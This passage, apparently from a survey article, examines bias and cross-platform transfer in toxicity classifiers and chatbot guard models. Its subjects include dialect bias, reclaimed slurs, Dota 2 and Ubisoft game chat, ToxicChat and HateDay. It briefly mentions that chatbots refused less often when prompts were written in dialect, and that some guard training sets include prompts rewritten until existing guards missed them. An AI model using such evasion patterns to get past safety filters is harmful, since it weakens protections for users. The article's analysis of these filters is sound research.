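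Davidson and colleagues instead compared only tweets that contained the same word. For each classifier, the table shows the rate of harmful labels on AAE users' tweets divided by the rate on white-aligned tweets.

| Training corpus | Label | All tweets | With the n-word ending in "-a" | With "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
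| Davidson | Hate speech | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta | Abusive | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the ratios shrink towards 1, but this supports the objection less than it seems to. The Davidson and Founta classifiers gave one of their two harmful labels to more than 99% of tweets containing either word, whoever wrote them, so many of the ratios could hardly have been far from 1. This also explains the 2.7 in the Founta rows. The Founta classifier labeled tweets by AAE users "hateful" rather than "abusive" more often, but it flagged nearly everything in both groups.

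The published figures suggest that, roughly, the n-word and "bitch" explain at most a quarter of the difference in flagging rates between AAE and white-aligned users' tweets. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned users' tweets, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if every such tweet was flagged because of the word, that would account for only about 3.3 percentage points of the difference, which was about 14 points for the Davidson classifier and 15 for Founta's. Other swear words and slang could explain a good deal of the remainder.

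Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained BERT on the same two corpora and replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning. This cut the percentage that the classifiers labelled hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20 to 30%. They also sorted AAE tweets by four kinds of grammatical feature, and the labels followed a similar pattern for all four. Word choice therefore seems to matter more than grammar. However, all the reworded tweets were AAE, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap between dialects comes from swearing.

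*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of sentences that were similar in meaning but had very different scores, one very bad and the other very good, based on the pooled results of six toxicity and sentiment tools. In film reviews from YouTube, the worse-scored sentence contained more African American English expressions in 48% of the 568 pairs, and fewer in 37%. In spoken interviews, the figures were 77% and 12% of 243 pairs. Leaving out sentences with swear words made no significant difference to the results.

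The count of AAE expressions is a doubtful measure of dialect, which weakens this evidence against the objection. The count relies on a dictionary of Black speech with more than 1,800 entries. Resende and colleagues found about one match per sentence both in interviews with African Americans and in interviews with white speakers from Ohio, so the dictionary evidently includes many expressions that everyone uses. Longer sentences are also likely to contain more of these expressions, and the pairs were matched only on meaning, not length.

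The objection is limited because some of what a classifier treats as profanity is part of the dialect. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", so a comparison that holds "ass" fixed removes part of the dialect difference it was meant to study. Whether the classifier reacts to the word or to the dialect matters for repairing it, but in both cases someone loses a harmless post.

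### Reclaimed slurs and the speech of LGBTQ users

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them and use it among themselves as a friendly or neutral word. The early evidence that filters misclassify this use has the same weakness as the early dialect studies. Later studies address this weakness by holding the words fixed.

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran a widely used toxicity scorer on tweets by prominent American drag queens. Many of the queens received higher toxicity scores than white nationalists. The researchers attribute this partly to "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that help members of the community cope with hostility. But an account's average score also depends on its topics and on how much its owner swears. White nationalists can also lower their scores by expressing racism politely, so the comparison combines false alarms about drag queens with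 missed hate from white nationalists.

HateCheck, a set of short test sentences published in 2021, avoids this problem by using the same word in hateful and harmless sentences. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, while another sentence uses "queer" to insult the reader. HateCheck tested two research models and two commercial moderation services. The four systems recognised only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs as harmless, with the commercial services doing worst, but they made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea".

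That contrast fits the second route, since classifiers have probably seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but few slurs used in solidarity. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) interpret it the same way in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. These tests show that the error occurs, but they don't establish its cause because nobody varied the training data.

Sabadin and colleagues also ran HateCheck on current guard models, the classifiers that screen chatbot conversations. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, flagged 52% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, compared with 60% to 82% for the older models.

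The next table covers harmless English sentences that resemble hate speech, including quoted insults and mentions of identity groups. It also covers hateful sentences with no slurs or swear words.

| Guard model | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% |

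The larger Qwen3Guard improved on the smaller one in both columns. PolyGuard missed almost nothing, but it also flagged most of the harmless sentences. These models are built to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, so HateCheck doesn't quite match their purpose. But the test has been public since 2021 and may have been in their training data, which would inflate their scores. The three researchers work for or advise a company that develops behaviour-based detectors, so they have an interest in showing that vocabulary is a poor guide.

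### Five dialects and three image filters

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) reports the largest matched test so far, an audit of the filters that check a written prompt before an image generator draws it. GPT-5.4 rewrote each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from Standard American English into five dialects, which gave 23,080 rewritten prompts. Each rewritten prompt describes the same picture as its original, so differences in topic can't explain the results.

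A filter might also react to any unfamiliar text, dialect or not. As a control, Kim and colleagues added random typos to each Standard prompt until CLIP, a model that represents texts as points in space according to their content, placed the misspelled prompt as far from the original as it placed the dialect version. Subtracting the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect version leaves the part specific to the dialect.

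The table shows changes in percentage points for two of the filters. NSFW-T, an open classifier, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard English. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 30.0% of the harmful ones.

| Dialect | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | Beyond the effect of typos | OpenAI: harmful prompts caught | Beyond the effect of typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | +16.8 | +16.8 | −3.1 | −2.0 |
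| Chicano English | +28.2 | +28.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Singaporean English | +5.7 | +5.3 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Indian English | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | −7.4 | −4.6 | −1.8 |

NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in Standard English, and typos had almost no effect on it. OpenAI's filter hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it missed slightly more harmful ones. Typos account for over half of its loss on Jamaican English and over a third on AAE, which means that much of this weakness is a general difficulty with unusual text.

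The third filter, LatentGuard, caught 37.3% of harmful prompts in Standard English and 52.4% in AAE. Kim and colleagues say it "over-flags" harmful prompts in dialect, but a filter is supposed to catch harmful prompts, so the gap is better described as weaker screening of Standard English. LatentGuard's false flags on harmless AAE prompts more than doubled, from 3.8% to 8.1%, but typos explain most of the increase.

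The near-zero results for Indian English suggest that the filters don't penalise every departure from Standard English. For harmful prompts, this may be because the Indian English versions were almost identical to the originals, with a CLIP similarity of 0.97 out of 1. The harmless ones differed more (0.75), about as much as the Singaporean ones (0.74), which NSFW-T did flag more often. So distance from Standard English can't fully explain the results for harmless prompts.

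PromptGuard, however, which alters the prompt's representation inside the generator instead of blocking the prompt, spoiled 39.7% of harmless images requested in Indian English, compared with 20.2% in Standard English. An image counts as spoiled if it matches the request clearly less well than the image made without PromptGuard, which can also happen because the picture is of lower quality.

The main weakness of the audit is that no native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. In one example, GPT-5.4 changed "unmade bed" to "unmade bed all messed up", and the NSFW-T score for the whole prompt rose from 0.07 to 0.69. The filter may have reacted to the dialect, to the added words, or to a caricature that no speaker would write. Kim and colleagues had another model translate all the prompts back and found that the meaning was preserved, but this step could also have removed the wording that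 triggered the filter.

Chatbots may also be more permissive towards dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models' refusals fell almost to zero when instructions were written in AAE or Singaporean English, but rose when users wrote in Standard English and said they were Black. The drop in refusals resembles the OpenAI filter's failure to detect harm, though refusing a request is different from labelling a text.

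### How far the source platform is responsible

Both of the 2019 studies used only Twitter corpora, so they can't show whether another source would have produced less bias, but they do show that Twitter alone doesn't determine the size of the bias. When the same kind of classifier was run on the same test tweets, the version trained on Golbeck's corpus labelled AAE users' tweets as harassment 1.4 times as often as the comparison group's, and the version trained on Davidson's labelled them as offensive 2.7 times as often. The builders' search terms, definitions and raters must account for much of the difference. Twitter contributes indirectly to the higher figure, because a Hatebase search would probably have found much less AAE on a platform with few AAE speakers.

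The bias can also arise in a classifier trained without Twitter data. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a BERT classifier trained on the Kaggle Wikipedia corpus, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in Standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for Standard English, a ratio close to those of the Twitter classifiers. For "identity hate" the scores were 0.046 and 0.005. A Wikipedia corpus with few harmless uses of reclaimed slurs could produce such a result. A difference in swearing could too, since the AAE tweets also scored more than twice as high for obscenity. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and didn't match the two sets by topic or wording.

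Only Kim and colleagues changed the dialects in a training corpus and measured the effect. They trained the type of model behind NSFW-T on their own prompts, keeping the total number fixed and varying the share in dialect. With no dialect prompts, the false positive rate on the five dialects differed from the rate on Standard English by an average of 11.5 points, mostly because the model flagged too many harmless dialect prompts. The difference fell to 5.2 points with 0.5% in dialect and to 0.1 with 1%. Each dialect prompt kept the label of its Standard English original, so biased raters can't have caused the gap, and the absence of dialect prompts was enough to produce it.

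One per cent of that training set is only about 40 prompts, or eight per dialect. A real corpus would probably need many more, because the same model wrote all the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and people who speak a dialect write much less uniformly.

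## Transfer to game chat and chatbot conversations

People write tweets, news comments and forum posts for an audience, mostly in whole sentences, and a stranger can usually tell what they are about. In contrast, a Dota 2 player types a few words to the other players in the middle of a match, and a chatbot user types a request to a machine. If the source platform matters much to a classifier, the effect should be visible when a classifier trained on public posts is tested on game chat or chatbot conversations.

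### What players type

Messages in CONDA, the Dota 2 corpus, average 3.7 words, even though Weld and colleagues merged consecutive lines by the same player. Players often spread a sentence over several lines, as with "Easiest game of my life", which was originally three lines.

About one word in nine in the game chat is gaming slang, and some of that slang is itself insulting. "Ez" ("easy") appears 1,932 times in the roughly 2,900 messages that raters marked as implicitly toxic, so it could appear in up to two thirds of them. A classifier trained on tweets has probably had no training examples of "ez" used as a taunt. "Gg" ("good game") is harder to classify because roughly nine in ten uses are harmless and the rest are in toxic messages, sometimes as sarcasm.

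Violent words mostly describe the game. "Dead" appears 89 times in harmless messages and nine times in implicitly toxic ones. The meaning can also depend on earlier lines. "Not a good pudg" came after "worst hookshot ever" and was aimed at the person playing Pudge, one of the game's characters, though on its own it looks like a comment on the character. "Happy fuck you day" came after "gg" and was friendly.

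### Accuracy scores on Dota 2 chat

Weld and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on each of four corpora and tested it on the other three. The table gives accuracy, the share of texts labelled correctly. The last row gives the approximate accuracy of a program that never flags anything, based on the share of harmless texts in each corpus, and isn't from their paper.

| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy | Stormfront | Fox News | CONDA |
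|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | – | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Stormfront | 0.71 | – | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Fox News | 0.69 | 0.82 | – | 0.81 |
| CONDA | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.67 | – |
| *Flag nothing* | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

A classifier that flagged nothing in CONDA would score 0.80, because 80.3% of the messages are harmless. The best of the three classifiers, trained on Stormfront, scored 0.83, which means it got only three more messages right in every hundred. Weld and colleagues nevertheless take the scores of 0.81 to 0.83 as a sign that toxicity in Dota 2 overlaps with the hate, sexism and racism in the other corpora.

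The Stormfront classifier labelled about three more messages in a hundred correctly than flagging nothing would. This gain is the number of toxic messages it caught minus the number of harmless ones it wrongly flagged. About 20 messages in a hundred are toxic, so it caught at least 15% of them, but the exact share can't be calculated from accuracy alone. A BERT model trained on game chat from CONDA reached 0.92 on the harder task of telling four kinds of message apart. The Stormfront classifier therefore achieved about a quarter of the improvement over flagging nothing that training on game chat makes possible.

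Transfer from CONDA to the other corpora looks even worse. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the CONDA classifier scores slightly higher than a program that flags nothing, and on the other two corpora it scores lower. Weld and colleagues attribute its score of 0.87 on Stormfront to shared characteristics of toxic language, but a program that flags nothing would score 0.89.

### Two games from one publisher

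*ToxBuster* (Yang, Maricar and colleagues, 2023) describes the games company Ubisoft's own corpus and classifier. The corpus contains 194,983 lines of chat from Rainbow Six Siege, a first-person shooter, and For Honor, a game of hand-to-hand combat. The team favoured matches with a lot of chat or at least one reported player, so the toxic shares, 32% and 21%, are poor estimates for ordinary matches. Three raters labelled each line, choosing from eight kinds of toxicity, including insults, threats and spam.

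ToxBuster is a BERT model that reads the earlier chat lines of a match along with the new one. It also receives a code for who wrote each line, which team they were on, and whether the line went to the team or to everyone. When the chat is too long for BERT, ToxBuster drops the oldest lines first.

A fuller paper by Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023), *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, measures how much this context helps. On Rainbow Six Siege, weighted F1 was 0.77 without earlier lines, 0.82 with the earlier lines visible to the player, and 0.83 with speaker codes added. On Dota 2, all the context added less than half a point. The researchers suggest this is because the Dota 2 data contains only messages sent to everyone. Context helps in some games, but a classifier that reads single messages can still do well once it has learned the game's vocabulary.

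ToxBuster's reported advantage over existing tools is much larger, but part of it comes from how recall was calculated. On Rainbow Six Siege, Yang and colleagues give ToxBuster a recall of 84%, compared with 24% for Perspective and 29% for Cleanspeak, a commercial keyword filter. But ToxBuster's figure is an average over all classes, including the harmless lines that make up 68% of the corpus, while the other tools' figures seem to cover only toxic lines. By ToxBuster's measure, a program that flagged nothing would have a recall of 68%. The published results for harmless lines imply that ToxBuster caught roughly 74% of toxic lines, still a large gain over the other tools, with a precision of about 81%.

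Some of the remaining gap comes from how toxicity is defined. Spam makes up 36% of the toxic lines in Rainbow Six Siege and 10% of those in For Honor, and Perspective isn't meant to detect spam. Its recall was 24% on the first game and 38% on the second. If it caught no spam at all, it caught about 38% of the other toxic lines in Rainbow Six Siege and 42% in For Honor, so most of the difference in recall between the games comes from how much spam they contain.

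### Transfer between games and news comments

Yang and colleagues also trained ToxBuster on each of four corpora and tested it on all four. The scores appear to be weighted F1, and the last row is again calculated from the share of harmless texts.

| Trained on | Rainbow Six Siege | For Honor | Dota 2 | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Six Siege | **0.85** | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| For Honor | 0.82 | **0.90** | 0.82 | 0.42 |
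| Dota 2 | 0.73 | 0.86 | **0.85** | 0.90 |
| Civil Comments | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.82 | **0.95** |
| *Flag nothing* | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

Classifiers transfer between the two Ubisoft games with little loss. The one trained on Rainbow Six Siege was 1 point behind the For Honor classifier on For Honor, and the gap in the other direction was 4 points. In the earlier paper, which scores each kind of toxicity separately, a classifier that had never seen For Honor had an F1 of 84.5 on that game, compared with 85.1 for one trained on it. A new model trained only on For Honor needed about 25,000 labelled lines to match the classifier that had never seen the game.

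These games differ in genre, characters and maps, but the same company sampled the matches and wrote the definitions. They are therefore one of the better tests of changing the source while keeping the labelling the same, and the change had very little effect. This result can't show that platforms in general matter little, because two action games by one publisher may share many players and much of their slang.

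Training on news comments lowered scores more, by 18 points on Rainbow Six Siege and 14 on For Honor. On Dota 2, however, classifiers trained on news comments did as well as those trained on For Honor and better than those trained on Rainbow Six Siege. Yang and colleagues suggest that toxic language changes over time, and that the Dota 2 and news corpora are similar because both are older. As support, they cite the Dota 2 classifier's score of 0.90 on news comments, but a classifier that flagged nothing would score 0.88.

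The very low scores on news comments need a different explanation. To score 0.42, the For Honor classifier must have flagged more than half of the harmless comments. Raters marked individual words in the Ubisoft games but labelled whole messages in the other two corpora. A news comment averages 55 words and a line of game chat three or four, so a classifier that detects toxic words has many more words it could flag in a news comment. If this is the cause, the low scores result from the labelling format combined with the length of the text, and have little to do with topic.

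The paper's results for three existing tools are hard to believe. Perspective, Cleanspeak and Detoxify (a public BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments) each caught 1% to 3% of the toxic Dota 2 lines in CONDA. For Cleanspeak that is about 460 lines, yet three common swear words appear nearly 2,000 times in CONDA's explicitly toxic messages. Perspective's precision was 11%, while flagging lines at random would give 24%. ToxBuster did far better on Dota 2 when trained on the same news comments as Detoxify. A mistake in the comparison, perhaps labels matched to the wrong messages, seems more likely than the tools performing this badly.

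### Players reported by other players

Yang and colleagues also ran ToxBuster on a week of Rainbow Six Siege chat. With the threshold set for 90% precision on labelled data, it flagged 82.1% of the players who had been reported for their chat. This figure is a kind of recall, although they describe it as high precision from the players' perspective. The classifier also flagged 26.4% of the players who had not been reported for chat. Because only 5.5% of all players had been reported for chat, reported players made up about 15% of those flagged.

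A player whom nobody reported for abuse may still have been abusive. Many players ignore abuse, and the game let them give only one reason for a report, so someone who cheated and swore would often be reported for cheating. But the flags may mostly be for spam rather than abuse. At this threshold, ToxBuster caught 67% of the spam in the labelled data, 14% of the hate and harassment, and 1% of the insults. By those rates, nearly nine in ten of the toxic lines it caught were spam. People who type a lot are also more likely both to trigger a flag and to annoy someone into reporting them. The 82.1% is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognises what players mean by toxic chat.

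### Dota 2 chat in 2025

A later test suggests that knowledge from other platforms carries over to Dota 2 better than the ToxBuster comparison implies. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025) used a different set of Dota 2 messages. They trained a support vector machine on the Kaggle Wikipedia corpus, using a language model to turn each comment into a numerical summary of its meaning. They also trained two small language models, DistilBERT and DialoGPT, on about 2,600 Dota 2 messages, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to classify messages without giving them any examples.

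The false positive rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Labelled training data | Test messages | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Wikipedia comments | 654 | 61% | 3% |
| DistilBERT | Dota 2 messages | 654 | 92% | 4% |
| DialoGPT | Dota 2 messages | 654 | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 100 | 84% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | None | 100 | 91% | 9% |

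Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen rank the models by F1, with DistilBERT first at 0.94 and GPT-4 second at 0.87. But the GPT models were tested on a smaller set, and only 32% of its messages were toxic, compared with about 45% in the larger set. This difference lowers the GPT models' F1. If 45% had been toxic, GPT-4 would have scored about 0.90. The smaller set also had only 32 toxic messages, so each one changes recall by about 3 percentage points, and the difference in recall between GPT-4 and DistilBERT is not meaningful.

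On Dota 2 messages, the Wikipedia classifier wrongly flagged about as few as DistilBERT but missed far more of the toxic ones. Much of what it had learned still applied, since it would score a random toxic message higher than a random harmless one about 90% of the time. A lower threshold could therefore recover some of the missed messages.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the two models also differ in type. Model type clearly matters, since DialoGPT was trained on the same game messages as DistilBERT and did worse than the Wikipedia classifier on both measures.

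GPT-4 is the most informative case. It had no labelled game chat and was already an old model in 2025, yet it agreed with the raters on 91 of the 100 messages. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrongly flagged ordinary game terms, nicknames and criticism of someone's play, and GPT-4 made fewer of these mistakes. We would expect this if unfamiliar language causes most of the difficulty with game chat. If Dota 2 players had very different standards of toxicity, knowing the slang wouldn't be enough. But 100 messages are too few to settle this, and a model that agrees with the raters on most messages could still disagree with them about "ez".

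### Real prompts to a chatbot

Chatbot users more often ask the chatbot to write something offensive than insult someone in a public argument. A polite request can therefore count as toxic even if it contains none of the words that a comment classifier has learned to flag.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *TOXICCHAT* to test classifiers on chatbot conversations. They sampled prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023, and kept only the first message of each conversation. Four of the researchers labelled the corpus of 10,166 prompts, of which 7.1% are toxic.

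ToxicChat used Perspective to reduce manual labeling. Perspective scored 4,668 of the first 7,599 prompts below about 0.04, and ToxicChat labeled these harmless without human review. In a trial, this rule missed one of 48 toxic prompts. Any toxic prompts it missed in the full corpus are labeled harmless, which can only inflate Perspective's measured recall.

Even so, the existing tools missed nearly everything at their standard thresholds in 2023.

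| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6 |
| ToxDectRoberta, trained on tweets | 75.9% | 22.4% | 34.6 |
| HateBERT, based on banned Reddit forums | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6 |

Perspective's figures imply that it flagged only about 11 prompts in the test half of the corpus, ten of them correctly. OpenAI's tool did little better, although the company had trained it on some of its own user data as well as public corpora. HateBERT had the opposite problem and flagged most of the prompts. Lin and colleagues say they scored only human-labelled prompts, but HateBERT's precision and recall are arithmetically possible only if they also included the screened prompts.

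The threshold explains much of Perspective's failure. Lin and colleagues used the recommended 0.7, but the screening trial suggests that about 98% of toxic prompts score above 0.04, compared with 39% of all prompts. So Perspective ranks toxic prompts above most harmless ones. A site that lowered the threshold to 0.04 would catch nearly all toxic prompts, but only about 18% of its flags would be correct.

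### One model, eight training sets

Lin and colleagues then varied only the training data. They trained RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, on six outside datasets separately, on all six together, and on the training half of their own corpus. They shrank the larger datasets so that size wouldn't determine the result, and tested every version on the chatbot prompts.

| Training text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
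|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Tweets | 22.6% | 15.9% | 18.6 |
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 |
| Statements written by GPT-3 (ToxiGen) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5 |
| Openings of sentences from web pages | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7 |
| Conversations with older chatbots (ConvAbuse) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 |
| All six together | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 |
| Chatbot prompts (ToxicChat) | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 |

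The version trained on Jigsaw's comments scored 28.4, and the one trained on chatbot prompts scored 72.1. The gap is mostly in recall. Both versions wrongly flagged only about 1% to 2% of harmless prompts, but the first caught 19% of the toxic ones and the second caught 69%, which a difference in prevalence can't explain.

Pooling the datasets didn't solve the problem, since the pooled classifier did worse than two of the classifiers trained on a single dataset, perhaps because the pool included film reviews, which aren't a toxicity corpus. The source of the tweets is also unclear. Lin and colleagues attribute them to Waseem and Hovy but describe 31,935 tweets, 7% of them hateful, which doesn't match that corpus.

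ConvAbuse was the best outside source and the only one made of conversations with chatbots. This is modest evidence for an effect of the platform, since ConvAbuse has its own definition and raters, just as the tweets do. Training on it still scored 20 points lower than training on ToxicChat, where the same four people labelled the training and test prompts under the same definition. That definition also includes "undesired content" that raters of Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments weren't asked to look for. The 44-point gap between Jigsaw and ToxicChat therefore reflects differences in both text and definition, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

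Giving a classifier more of the conversation made almost no difference, unlike in Rainbow Six Siege. A classifier that saw both the prompt and Vicuna's answer scored 72.6, and one that saw only the answer scored 63.3.

### Guard models and their training prompts

Chatbot developers now mostly use guard models, which learn directly from prompts and answers. *HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, compares several of them on ToxicChat. The table gives each model's F1 on toxic prompts and the broad origin of its training data.

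| Guard model | Parameters | Training text | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Collected and labelled | 51.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | Collected and synthetic | 65.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Collected and synthetic | 68.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | Collected and labelled | 70.8 |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | Collected, then machine-translated | 71.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | Synthetic | 72.9 |
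| NemoGuard | 8 billion | Collected and synthetic | 75.6 |
| HaloGuard | 0.8 billion | Synthetic | 83.5 |
| HaloGuard | 4 billion | Synthetic | 84.5 |

All of these models do far better than the comment classifiers of 2023. But most of the older guard models, though roughly five to a hundred times larger than RoBERTa-base, still score no higher than the 72.1 it reached after training on about 5,000 prompts from the same chatbot. Training on prompts from these users, labeled by these raters, evidently teaches a classifier things that training on chatbot prompts in general does not.

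The collected prompts come from a few overlapping sources. Stepanov and Smechov (2026) report in *Opir* that the Aegis 2.0 corpus takes its prompts from a set of conversations released by Anthropic. WildGuard's training set mixes prompts written by language models with real attempts to get round chatbots' rules. PolyGuard extends that set to 17 languages, and Stepanov and Smechov's own guard models, also called Opir, use parts of both WildGuard's set and Aegis 2.0. Research on chatbots thus reuses a few corpora, a familiar weakness of research on social media.

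The rest is synthetic. For Opir, language models wrote 30 unsafe prompts for each of 996 categories of content, then rewrote some of them until existing guards failed to detect them. HaloGuard's training set has 1.26 million records, built from a written list of rules with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful prompt, the developers generated a harmless one on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary. A question about how to start a fire undetected might be paired with one about how investigators find out where a fire began. This directly addresses the problem of "football" in Waseem and Hovy's corpus, because a word that appears equally often in harmful and harmless prompts can't predict the label.

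HaloGuard's lead on ToxicChat doesn't clearly show that synthetic data transfers better. Its developers imitated the style of real prompts, including prompts from the training portions of public benchmarks, and some of these may have come from ToxicChat's training half. They also ran the comparison themselves.

Scores for the same guard model also vary between papers. The smallest Qwen3Guard scores 65.1 on ToxicChat in *HALOGUARD 1.0* but 74.7 in *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3Guard can label a prompt safe, unsafe or "controversial", so the difference may depend on whether the testers counted controversial prompts as flagged. At almost 10 points, it is larger than the gap between the model scoring closest to Llama Guard and most of the other older models.

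Stepanov and Smechov report a third set of results as macro-F1. These scores can't be compared with the others because macro-F1 gives half the weight to harmless prompts, which are easy to classify. On ToxicChat's toxicity labels, a guard model from NVIDIA scored highest, at 0.85, and the larger Opir model scored 0.83. The smallest Opir model scored 0.43, below the roughly 0.48 that a program would get by flagging nothing. Training on suitable prompts evidently doesn't guarantee good transfer if the model is very small.

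Differing definitions of harm cause trouble here as well. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its errors on English benchmarks. They judged the benchmark wrong in 77% of the misses, where the benchmark labeled a prompt harmful and HaloGuard classified it as safe, but in only 3% of the false alarms. They consider "Tell me a joke about men" harmless, for example. They were judging their own model by their own rules, so the 77% doesn't establish that the benchmarks are wrong, but it suggests that many of the misses are disagreements about what counts as harm, which a model that understood prompts better would not resolve.

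### From prompts to other kinds of text

Guard models can fail badly when the form of the text changes. Pham and colleagues tested them on logs of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 74.7 on ToxicChat but only 9.8 on the agent logs in the ATBench benchmark. Llama Guard 3 scored 7.3 on the same logs. A model trained on agent logs scored 71.1, so the task was feasible.

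They then took 1,000 cases from public safety corpora, including ToxicChat, and had a language model rewrite them as conversations and agent logs. Further training on these raised Qwen3Guard's ATBench score to 46.7. Adding training objectives that rewarded the model for treating versions of the same case alike and for avoiding overconfidence raised the score to 66.4 and barely changed the ToxicChat result. Much of the failure on agent logs seems to come from the unfamiliar format, which a fairly small amount of data can fix. The original prompts and their harms came from the kinds of corpora that guard models already use.

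The benchmarks in these three papers provide much less evidence about transfer in the reverse direction, from chatbot prompts to social media, because none of them consists of social media posts. The guard models' many false alarms on HateCheck suggest that they may also flag harmless posts, but HateCheck's sentences were written for the test. The closest real text is PAN12, a collection of chat logs used to study sexual predators. Stepanov and Smechov tested whether four classifiers could name the type of harm in these conversations, and the classifiers were right 39% to 47% of the time. Naming the type of harm is harder than deciding whether there is any, so those figures don't show how many abusive social media posts a guard model would miss.

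## Tests on random samples of live posts

A moderation filter processes everything people post, and nearly all of it is harmless. Research corpora usually contain a larger share of hateful posts, even when they come from the same platform, because their builders add extra ones, mostly of kinds they knew how to search for.

Searching by keyword can miss most of the hate on a platform. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) searched Nigerian tweets for 89 hate-related words and 45 names of groups often targeted by hate, and also labelled a random sample of about 30,000 tweets. About 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the search terms. Keyword searches also return many posts that aren't hateful. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) searched a full day of tweets for nine phrases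 such as "exterminate muslims". Only five of the 90 matches were real calls for violence.

### One day on Twitter

The broadest test on random posts uses HateDay, a dataset of 240,000 tweets (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, *HATEDAY*, 2024). The tweets come from a collection of all public tweets, about 375 million, from 24 hours in September 2022. The collection captured each tweet about ten minutes after posting, before moderators could have removed much. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues left out retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English.

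Three raters labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", counted as hateful. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

Tonneau and colleagues ran public classifiers, Perspective, and two small language models on these tweets. For comparison, they ran the same models on a sample of the public hate speech corpora for each language or country, and on HateCheck in the six languages it covers. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed HateCheck to test 29 separate abilities with hand-written hateful sentences and harmless look-alikes. They chose the abilities after interviewing civil society groups and reviewing research.

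Mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the research corpora and 9.4% on HateDay. The table shows the best model for each HateDay sample, which was Perspective for all but the German-language and Nigerian samples.

| Sample | Research corpora | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| German | 64.3% | 97.2% | 19.3% |
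| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | – | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | 31.4% | – | 6.5% |
| India | 61.9% | – | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 65.7% | – | 30.9% |
| United States | 58.9% | – | 12.3% |
| Kenya | 31.6% | – | 9.1% |

The best models score about 20% on average on HateDay, twice the average for all models. Scores average 23.1% for the European languages and 9.3% for the other three, but they are no higher for English than for Arabic. Scores for French are barely lower than on the research corpora.

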